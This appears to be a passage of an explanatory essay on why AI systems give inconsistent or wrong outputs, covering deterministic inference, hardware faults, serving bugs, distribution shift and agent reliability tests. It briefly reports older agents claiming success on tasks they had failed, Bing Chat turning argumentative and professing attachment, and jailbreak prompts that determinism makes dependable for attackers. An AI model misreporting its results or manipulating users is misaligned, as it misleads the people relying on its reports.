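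Thinking Machines Lab regards varying outputs at temperature 0 as a fault that engineers should fix. An engineer who changes a program and gets a different answer needs to know whether the change caused it, which is harder to tell if the server's outputs already vary. Varying outputs also cause problems for auditors. Xin and colleagues point out that if inference is deterministic, anyone with the same set-up can rerun a request and check the output bit for bit. An auditor could use this to confirm that a company had used the model it claimed to use. Conde and colleagues warn that safety audits of image generators may be hard to compare unless auditors report the batch size and hardware.

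Determinism can also make training more stable. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, receives a score for each one, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. Companies often use one program to generate the answers and another to adjust the weights. If the two programs round numbers differently, they assign different probabilities to the same answer, so the model is in effect trained on answers from a slightly different model.

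In one such training run at Thinking Machines Lab, the model's score collapsed partway through. When the lab made the two programs' results identical, training went smoothly. Xin and colleagues got similar results with a small reasoning model. With ordinary software, its average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 between steps 299 and 500, and its success rate on competition mathematics dropped from 29.2% to 8.5%. With Detent, the reward reached 0.843 and the run remained stable through step 600.

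Thinking Machines Lab also prevented the collapse without making the results identical, by adding a mathematical correction for the mismatch. The experiments show that small rounding differences can ruin a training run, but not that every developer needs deterministic software to avoid it.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, take the opposite view and write that "deterministic inference kills". They argue that a language model represents a range of possible outputs with different probabilities, and that reducing this range to one fixed answer per prompt hides how uncertain the model is and what else it might do.

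The paper also makes four specific claims. Testing one answer per prompt underestimates both what a model can do and how easily it fails when someone rewords an instruction. Some abilities that appear in larger models when researchers sample many answers seem to vanish when they take only the most probable one. Methods that combine several lines of reasoning work worse if every line is the same. Finally, rare but dangerous outputs may never appear in a test that looks at a single answer.

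Safety tests run only at temperature 0 can miss harmful answers that a model gives at higher temperatures. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 1% of the time at temperature 1. A tester who uses temperature 0 may see the same harmless answer on every run, while one who samples 100 answers at temperature 1 has a 63% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

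But this is an argument for sampling many answers, and deterministic software doesn't prevent that. A tester can use seeds 1 to 1,000 and get 1,000 different draws from the model's probabilities. If the answer for seed 618 is harmful, the tester can reproduce it exactly and study it. CoRun and Detent both support seeded sampling. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from accidental variation in rounding, although much of their criticism of deterministic inference applies only to taking a single answer.

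Accidental variation is also a poor substitute for sampling. At temperature 0, it changes the output almost only when the top tokens are nearly tied, so it would hardly ever reveal an output that started with an improbable token. And it depends on server load, which is unrelated to how likely the model is to do harm.

Joshi and colleagues accept that identical outputs are valuable for debugging, regression tests and some scientific audits. For general use they prefer "distributional reproducibility", where the frequencies of different outputs stay stable even if individual answers vary, and "semantic stability", where the meaning or result stays the same. A customer may not care whether a chatbot writes "Queens, New York" or "New York City", but will care if it approves a refund in the morning and refuses the same one in the afternoon.

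They also warn that if a prompt gets past a model's safeguards once, a deterministic system will let it through every time, so an attacker who finds such a prompt can rely on it. Developers who learn of the prompt can also reproduce the failure, which should make it easier to fix. Whether attackers or developers gain more probably depends on who finds the prompt first.

Gond and colleagues would let operators choose for each request whether the output must be repeatable, since a test or an audit may need an exact repeat while creative writing benefits from variety. Their method and the seeded systems make this possible. The people who run a language model can therefore largely decide whether it repeats itself, and most have so far preferred speed to repeatability.

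## Whether the machinery carries out its instructions faithfully

Even with fully deterministic software, a model can give a different answer if a chip gets a calculation wrong. A particle from space can change stored data, a defective chip can miscalculate, and the software between a model and its chips can contain bugs. Rounding differences are not faults of this kind, because the processor is following its rounding rule.

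### Bit flips and error-correcting memory

Computers store data as bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A high-energy particle that hits a circuit can flip a bit from one value to the other, a change engineers call a single-event upset. *Struck by a cosmic ray*, a Space.com article, names cosmic rays and solar flares as sources of such particles.

The damage depends on which bit flips. In the BF16 format, flipping the last bit of 0.5 changes it to about 0.504. But some bits store the exponent, which sets the size of the number, and flipping the highest of these changes 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, deliberately flipped bits while training small language models. In their first experiment, only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect.

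Error-correcting memory stores extra bits so that it can detect and repair some flips. A small grid shows the principle. The four bits at the top left are data, and the other five make the number of 1s in every row and column even:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

If one bit flips, exactly one row and one column become odd. The wrong bit is where they cross, so the memory can flip it back. If two bits flip, some rows or columns become odd, but they don't show which two bits to repair.

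When three bits flip, the memory's error correction can add a fourth error. Suppose the top left bit flips, along with the bits to its right and below it. Only the middle row and middle column are now odd, so the memory flips the centre bit, which was correct. All four data bits are then wrong, but every row and column passes the check.

Real memory uses codes that need fewer extra bits, but the most common type has similar limits. Altenbernd and colleagues write that it corrects one-bit errors, detects but can't fix two-bit errors, and doesn't work against three or more. It also can't catch errors that happen during a calculation or on an unprotected connection. If a faulty circuit multiplies 6 by 7 and gets 43, the code will protect 43 in memory without detecting that it's wrong.

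### The Airbus A320 in 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet of altitude and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The crew diverted to Tampa. According to a notice from the French air accident investigators, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, the autopilot corrected the drop after four or five seconds. The drop probably happened during a switchover involving the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help control the aircraft's movement.

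Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that its analysis of a recent event showed intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Airbus' alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), located the vulnerability in one type of ELAC running software version L104. Earlier software versions on the same type of computer did not have it. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airbus told airlines to go back to version L103+ before the next flight, which would take about three working hours.

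The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the change compulsory. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) put the number of aircraft at about 6,000. EASA kept the requirement in a new directive, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (July 2026), which also allows other approved ELACs.

The cause of the drop remains uncertain. Clive Dyer, a radiation expert at the University of Surrey, suspects a cosmic ray from a distant exploding star. According to The Daily Beast's *JetBlue plane that suddenly plunged could have been hit by cosmic rays*, Dyer said radiation levels that day were unremarkable. The July directive calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor".

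Aircraft computers have to cope with such particles. According to *Single Event Upset*, a page from the Belgian space-weather centre STCE, bit flips in aircraft memory could reach about 60 per hour per gigabyte during a solar storm in November 2025. EASA says that a software update had introduced the A320's susceptibility. If so, someone who thinks that software never fails could reasonably call the A320 problem a design error, even though a physical fault triggered it. The problem required both a particle and a program that handled the damage badly.

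### Chips that miscalculate

Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, described a different problem in Google's machines, which they called "mercurial cores". A core is the part of a processor that carries out instructions, and a mercurial core sometimes carries them out wrongly without any warning. The resulting errors are called silent data corruption. Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, reported on tests across hundreds of thousands of Meta's machines and warned that such errors can destroy data and take engineers months to trace.

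Meta later put the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, according to a summary in ZenML's *LLMOps database*. The historical rate for bit flips from cosmic rays was one per million.

A defective chip may make errors only on particular calculations. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, investigated a GPU at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In one multiplication of two tables of numbers, the correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. It made these errors only when the inputs were in certain ranges. The researchers also trained a small language model on this GPU 50 times under identical settings, and only one run differed from the rest.

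*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports how often AI chips already known to be defective produced wrong outputs while training models. The median was 916,000 per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days. In *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), Zheng, Wang and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance by repeating the work that had exposed each fault. Some GPUs gave a wrong result every time, while others did so as rarely as once in 100 million repeats.

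Testing chips before use misses many faults. Only 25% of the faults in Zheng and colleagues' study appeared before the GPUs went into service, and 40% appeared around a year afterwards. The supplier's analysis suggests that repeated heavy calculation gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Standard stress tests also missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues report that one of Nvidia's diagnostic tools finds about 70% of defective GPUs, but finding a single one with such tools can take over eight hours.

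A more reliable check is to repeat a calculation on different chips and compare the results bit for bit. This works only if fault-free chips always agree, so it requires deterministic software. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) lists strict repeatability among the features that help Google test its machines and detect failures. Zheng and colleagues found that deterministic training caused no measurable slowdown and cut debugging time by 70%.

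### Why rare faults become common in large systems

Lei and colleagues' monitoring system found 18 incidents of silent corruption, on 13 faulty GPUs, in 35 million GPU-hours of training. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, so this is one incident per 1.94 million GPU-hours. Dividing that figure by the number of GPUs gives the average time between incidents:

| GPUs running together | Average time between incidents |
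|---|---|
| 1 | 222 years |
| 1,000 | 81 days |
| 10,000 | 8 days |
| 100,000 | 19 hours |

A company that trains a model on 10,000 GPUs for 30 days uses 7.2 million GPU-hours and should expect 3.7 incidents. If they occur independently, its chance of having none is e^(−3.7), or about 2.5%. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) mentions a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that xAI has already built.

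The average describes individual GPUs poorly, because most will never have such an incident, while a defective one may have several, as the 18 incidents on 13 GPUs suggest.

Meta had a similar experience with Llama 3 in 2024. Its training run used 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one every three hours, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). Meta attributed six of the interruptions to silent corruption, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). ByteDance's rate would predict about 11 for a run of that size. Google estimated one incident every week or two while training its Gemini models.

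Meta's six silent errors caused only 1.4% of the interruptions. But the true number may have been higher, because an error that doesn't interrupt training is easy to miss. Lei and colleagues found that most of their incidents set off no alarm in the training software.

### What a faulty chip does to a model

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that a cloud company had withdrawn because of silent corruption. They trained the same model on each faulty server and on a sound one, using software that made all the sound servers produce identical results. Any difference in results therefore came from the faulty hardware.

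On the worst server, 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, while three servers made no errors in that test. The training error usually stayed close to normal, but the weights drifted away from those on the sound server. Changing the random seed has a similar effect, but here the change was unintended. When the researchers later fine-tuned models on the faulty servers, the training error sometimes jumped, and in some cases the faults ruined the weights.

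Altenbernd and colleagues found that faults did most harm in the stage of training that works out how to adjust the weights. Their software checked for suspicious adjustments, and repeating the latest training step when it found one largely prevented lasting damage. The team introduced these faults deliberately, at higher rates than occur in real systems. Real chips may also fail in messier ways. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a GPU and found that faults that corrupted a result usually flipped more than one bit.

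Such errors are also easy to mistake for software bugs. Zheng and colleagues describe ten training runs that ByteDance engineers started from the same saved model. The model's error eventually jumped in six of them, sometimes at completely different points. A software bug would normally have appeared at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware and traced the problem to a defective GPU.

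### Three bugs that made Claude worse

Software can also prevent a finished model from running as its developers intended. In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three bugs in the systems that ran the models, whose weights had not changed.

From 5 August, one bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version able to handle texts of up to a million tokens. At first it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to the way Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August.

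About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. For some users this happened many times, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server. Other users noticed nothing, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic began rolling out a fix on 4 September.

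Another bug came from a faulty configuration that Anthropic installed on 25 August on servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips. A feature meant to speed up the calculations occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic did not say how many users were affected, only that a small subset might have seen foreign words.

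The remaining bug was in the compiler that translated Anthropic's code for the TPUs. In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Different parts of the calculation could then give different results for which token was most probable. That token could be excluded from the selection as a result, so Anthropic added a workaround.

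In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote this part of its software and removed the workaround, believing it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. The software used a faster, approximate method to find the most probable tokens. This method should have been inaccurate only for very improbable tokens, but after compilation it sometimes returned completely wrong results, and only for certain batch sizes and configurations.

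Anthropic confirmed that this bug had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believed it might have affected some users of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, but again gave no number. The bug was especially hard to find because its effects depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

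The bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different systems, so they looked like random deterioration. Anthropic's usual tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could examine. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve its users.

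Only the compiler bug clearly made the chips do something other than what the programmers had written. A server that receives the wrong request can still follow all its instructions. But all three bugs should concern anyone who regards the weights as the program, because users could get answers that the same weights would have been very unlikely to produce if run correctly.

### How such faults compare with a model's own mistakes

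These cases show that computers sometimes depart from their instructions. But hardware faults cause only a tiny share of the wrong answers people get from language models.

In the tests by Xin and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B got about 6% of school mathematics problems wrong. If each answer occupies eight GPUs for one second, and ByteDance's rate of silent corruption in training also holds for inference, those GPUs would produce about 875 million answers per incident of corruption. At a 6% error rate, more than 52 million of those answers would be wrong even on perfect hardware. One defective chip could spoil many answers before anyone removed it, but it would have to spoil tens of millions to match the number the model gets wrong on its own.

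Bugs in the serving software can affect far more people, because a company installs the same software on many machines. In the worst hour of Anthropic's routing error, 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. Many of those requests may still have received good answers, but in that hour the bug could have caused about as many bad answers as the model's ordinary mistakes did.

When a chatbot gives a single wrong answer, the model is therefore the most likely cause. If many users find that a model has suddenly become worse, and its developer has not changed the weights, a recent change to the serving software is a more likely cause than a faulty chip.

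## Whether good behaviour survives changed conditions

A model can perform worse when people start using it differently, even if its hardware is sound and its software has no bugs. Conventional software has the same weakness, as the Ariane 5 failure showed. But developers know how well a trained model works mainly from its results on examples, and those results may not hold for cases unlike the examples.

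### What distribution shift does to a fixed system

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs that developers trained or tested a system on and those it meets in use. To define it more exactly, treat the finished model as a fixed function *f* that gives an output *f*(*x*) for each input *x*. A loss function *L* measures how bad that output is when the right answer is *y*. Let P be the distribution of inputs and right answers in the test, and Q their distribution in use. The model then has two expected losses:

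- In the test: the average of *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) when (*x*, *y*) comes from P
- In use: the average of *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) when (*x*, *y*) comes from Q

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, these averages are error rates. Both lines use the same function, so any difference between the averages comes from the difference between P and Q. A test estimates only the first average, and models that match on it can differ on the second, as the work on underspecification showed.

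Suppose a classifier gets 99% of common cases right and 60% of rare ones. If *w* is the share of rare cases, its accuracy is 0.99 × (1 − *w*) + 0.60 × *w*, or 0.99 − 0.39*w*.

| Share of rare cases | Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.6% | 14 |
| 10% | 95.1% | 49 |
| 30% | 87.3% | 127 |

The classifier is the same in every row, but it makes about nine times as many errors when 30% of cases are rare as when 1% are. The original test would give little warning of this, because if only 1% of the test cases were rare, a classifier that got every one of them wrong would still score 98.0%.

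In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. This happens, for example, when a self-driving car moves from a dry city to a snowy one.

In label shift, some answers become more or less common, while the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. Suppose a model finds 95% of tumours and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy scans. In a clinic where 10% of patients have a tumour, 1,000 scans produce 95 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so about two alarms in three are correct. In a screening programme where 1% of people have a tumour, 1,000 scans produce about 10 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so only about one in six is correct. The model is right about 95% of scans in both places, so measuring its accuracy would not reveal the problem.

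In concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes. If a phone company gives a dentist a number that is on the call-blocking app's blacklist, the app will keep blocking it, which is now a mistake. Training a model on more examples from before such a change doesn't help.

### New tests for old image classifiers

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) showed that even a small change in test data can make image classifiers less accurate. The researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures long used to compare classifiers. They followed the original procedures closely, but accuracy was 3% to 15% lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11% to 14% lower on the new ImageNet set.

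The classifiers that scored best on the old tests also scored best on the new ones, and each extra point on an old test went with more than one extra point on the new one. This counted against one possible explanation, that years of work on the same test pictures had produced classifiers suited to those pictures in particular. The researchers concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that the classifiers could not handle the difference.

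*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collected datasets in which the test data differ from the training data in ways that arise in actual use, such as medical images from a hospital that supplied none of the training images. Models trained with standard methods did substantially worse on the unfamiliar data.

### Weather that breaks the record

Weather forecasting is a harder test, because a heat record is hotter than anything in the past data for that place and time of year. Physics-based models solve equations for atmospheric motion that still hold on record-breaking days. AI models learn from a few decades of past weather, so one might expect them to fail on those days. This matters in practice because weather centres already use AI models, as *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) notes.

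*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues from the same year that seemed to confirm the fear. The study compared three AI models with a physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the size of the new record. Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that such models are structurally limited in unprecedented conditions.

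Van Velthoven and colleagues think the evidence doesn't support that conclusion. Each of the three AI models gives a single forecast and was trained to keep the squared error small. The average of the possible outcomes does this best. Suppose the record is 40°C and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to reach 36°C or 42°C. The best forecast by this measure is 39°C. If the record is broken, that forecast is 3 degrees too low, even if the model's estimate of the chances was exactly right.

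They therefore tested four newer AI systems that produce an ensemble, a set of many possible forecasts. In 2022 these systems did better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every range from two to ten days, including records broken by a wide margin. For wind, their advantage shrank as the records became more extreme.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) also looked at heat in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the new records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for the AI system WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced ECMWF's share to between 9% and 16%, but the AI systems still did better on scores that also penalise false alarms.

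A trained model can work well outside the range of its past data, at least for temperature, but how well it seems to work depends on the test. When Van Velthoven and colleagues changed only the dataset they treated as the true weather, the ranking of some models reversed.

### Users who ask for different things

The people who use a chatbot also change. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used a collection of a million real requests made to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They fine-tuned small language models on requests from one period, place or group of users, then tested them on requests from another. They compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on requests like those in the test, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which were better.

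Over 192 such combinations, the rival won 73% of the comparisons on average. When the requests came from a different group of users, it won 88%. If the shift had made no difference, each model should have won about equally often. Time also had an effect. One model trained on requests from the early months of the collection lost 53% of its comparisons on requests from a few months later and tied 15%.

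An answer that lost a comparison may have been only slightly worse. The models had 7 to 14 billion weights, far fewer than leading chatbots, which also learn from a much wider range of requests. The result is therefore most relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model for its current customers and then gains new ones.

The length of a conversation can also affect an AI system's behaviour. Rabanser and colleagues recount that when Microsoft launched Bing Chat in 2023, users found that it became argumentative or professed emotional attachment during long conversations. Microsoft responded by limiting how long conversations could run.

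### Robotaxis in floods and roadworks

Waymo's driverless taxis show that a system with a good average record can still fail in unusual conditions. The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that the company provides more than half a million trips a week. Waymo's own data, from 170 million miles of driving, suggest that its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians.

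On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car entered a flooded lane in San Antonio during extreme weather. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reports that the software could recognise standing water and slow the car, but still let it drive into the water on faster roads. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, while working on a permanent remedy, updated their maps and restricted where they could go in bad weather.

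The software slowed the car, so this wasn't simply a failure to recognise an unfamiliar scene. The mistake was to carry on, and either a trained model or an engineer's rule could have caused that.

Other unusual conditions have caused trouble. Robotaxis stopped in traffic and caused gridlock when the power failed across much of San Francisco one December. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past ramp-closure signs. In November 2026, Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

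Each of these situations is unlikely on any one trip, but at half a million trips a week, one that happens once in 100,000 trips happens five times a week.

It can also be hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Waymo said that by 17 November 2025 it had fully installed a software fix to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses. Nearly a year later, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into the fix because most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. This is a good reason to check the fix, but it doesn't prove that the fix failed, since the later count may cover a longer period and more trips.

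### An experiment with 15 agents

When an agent fails a reworded task, the new wording may not be the cause, because the agent might fail one run in three even with the original wording. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measured how much agents vary across repeated runs of the same task, as well as what happens when the task changes.

The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that may require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to book flights, change them or get refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

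Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which left rounding and server load among the remaining causes of variation. They could not set the temperature of the reasoning models, so they ran those with their usual settings.

The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways. GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. Other software made tool calls fail, for example with a time-out or a server error. The researchers also changed the format of the data and tools, so that "14:00:00" might become "2:00 PM". For each change, an agent's score is its accuracy under the new conditions divided by its original accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.90.

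After finishing a task, the agent also rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's results page, gives these ranges for the 15 agents, averaged over both sets of tasks:

| Measure | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome when nothing changes | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy kept after changes of format | 0.82 | 1.00 |
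| Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Match between confidence and actual success rate | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Higher confidence on successes than on failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.54 | 0.75 |

The top row is outcome consistency, calculated as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *p* is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)². With five runs, a task scores 0.36 if one run differs from the rest and 0.04 if they split three to two.

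Steady failure gets the same consistency score as steady success, so an inaccurate agent can score highly. In the GAIA results in Princeton's *Benchmark*, the least accurate agent answered 12.9% of the questions correctly and scored 0.84 for consistency. Two agents with accuracies of 73.3% and 79.2% had the same consistency score.

An early version of the study used a faulty formula that gave a task 0 for outcome consistency unless all five runs agreed, so the older figures for this measure are too low. The team corrected the formula after several readers pointed out the mistake.

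### What disturbed the agents and what did not

Agents tended to use the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a problem. Consistency also varied with the type of task. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model scored 0.84 for overall consistency on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA.

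Rewording also lowered accuracy more on GAIA, where the agents kept between 66% and 100% of it. A small misunderstanding may do no harm in a booking system, which allows only a few sensible actions, but an agent that misreads an open-ended question may start with the wrong web search and get further from the answer with every step.

Some of this apparent sensitivity may come from rewordings that changed the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, a customer with "3 checked bags" instead has "a few bags with me---three total". An agent could reasonably count a cabin bag among the three. That example comes from a stronger level of rewording than the main results used, but it shows how hard it is for an automatic method to keep every detail.

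By contrast, most agents coped very well with broken tools. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 kept at least 95% of their accuracy. The researchers call it counterintuitive that time-outs did less harm than typos.

The fault test was fairly mild, however. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, but the published code retries a failed call up to three times before the agent receives an error, and the retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. An agent would therefore get an error on only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of its calls. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the changes they tested cover only a small part of what agents encounter in real use, where databases move and whole interfaces change.

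The agents also became better calibrated. Older models often reported success when they had failed, while newer ones, especially Anthropic's Claude models, gave estimates closer to their real success rates. But a calibrated agent can still give little help in spotting errors. If it succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on all of them, its estimates are right on average but don't show which tasks to check. Agents have generally become better at telling likely successes from likely failures on the airline tasks, but not noticeably on GAIA.

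### The chance of succeeding every time

A company that gives an agent the same kind of job every day needs it to succeed repeatedly. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each run and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, it would need about a 98.7% chance of success on each run.

The Working Prototype's *Build for reliability* explains the two measures researchers use. "Pass^k" is the share of tasks an agent solves on all of *k* runs, while "pass@k" is the share it solves on at least one of them. For the agent above, with *k* = 8, pass^k is 43% and pass@k is almost 100%. When τ-bench was new, the best agents solved fewer than half of its retail customer-service tasks on a single run and fewer than a quarter on all eight runs.

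The average success rate isn't enough to calculate pass^k, the share of tasks an agent completes in all k runs. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on each run of every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90%, but over eight runs the first agent's pass^k is about 43% and the second's is 90%.

The data company Toloka recently tested 18 models on routine office tasks. In Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, GPT-5.5 came first, solving 52% of the tasks on all five runs and about 60% by the most generous count. If it had had a 60% chance of solving each task, it would have solved only about 8% of them on all five runs. It must therefore have solved many tasks almost every time and others hardly ever.

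### Whether enough capability would solve the problem

Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that reliability needs no separate study because a capable enough model would be reliable anyway. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and complete confidence in its answers is justified.

They accept this for a perfect model but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder ones. Until agents are perfect, users can't tell from accuracy alone whether an agent fails only on tasks they can learn to avoid.

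When accuracy is high, the objection is stronger than this reply suggests. At an average accuracy of *a*, outcome consistency is at least (2*a* − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. The ImageNet retests also give the objection some support, since the classifiers that did best on the old pictures also did best on the new ones.

But these figures measure accuracy under test conditions. The classifier's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 87.3% when rare cases became common. More capability would solve that problem only if it also improved the model's performance on the rare cases.

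The results for successive models are mixed. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that OpenAI's older GPT-5.2 was 60.3% accurate on the airline tasks and kept 87% of that accuracy when the tasks were reworded. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that the newer GPT-5.5 was 79.5% accurate and lost none of that accuracy after rewording. Outcome consistency rose only from 0.80 to 0.83. On GAIA, the Princeton team found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable overall than the models they replaced. The study doesn't include later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better.

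## Whether the remaining errors are random or systematic

One way to check an AI system's answer is to ask again and compare the answers. This works if the system's errors vary from run to run. If it makes the same mistake every time, the answers will agree, and the user may trust the wrong answer more than before.

### Bias and variance

Suppose some pipes are at 20°C and a thermometer beside them gives readings of 19, 21 and 23. The average reading is 21, so the thermometer has a bias of 1 degree. Its variance is the average squared distance of the readings from their own average, which is (4 + 0 + 4) / 3, or about 2.67. The average squared distance from the true temperature is (1 + 1 + 9) / 3, or about 3.67. That is the square of the bias plus the variance, and the same rule holds for any set of readings:

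error = bias² + variance

Averaging many independent readings reduces the variance but not the bias. If a thermometer reads about 1 degree too high on average and its readings have a variance of 2.7, the average of 100 readings will have a variance of only 0.027, but it will still be about 1 degree too high.

People can't average answers such as "yes" and "no", but they can take a vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model's runs are independent. The chance that the majority is right depends on how often a single run is right:

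| Number of runs | Each run is right 60% of the time | Each run is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

In the right-hand column, the model's answers vary as much as in the middle one, but voting makes the result worse. Voting removes the variation and leaves the most common answer, which may be wrong.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the result of a vote also depends on how the wrong answers are spread. If a model is right 40% of the time and gives each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, the right answer will win a vote over many runs. If all the wrong runs give the same answer, the right answer will lose by 60 to 40.

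*Minority Sentinel* (2026) traces the theory of majority voting to Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about groups of voters who are each right more often than not. The theorem assumes that the voters err independently. If 101 people copied their answer from the same newspaper, their votes would contain no more information than one vote.

### "The Hot Mess of AI"

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this split to study how AI systems fail. They wanted to know whether more capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or by being a "hot mess" that acts in no consistent way. They took bias as a sign of the former and variance as a sign of the latter, and defined a model's error-incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance:

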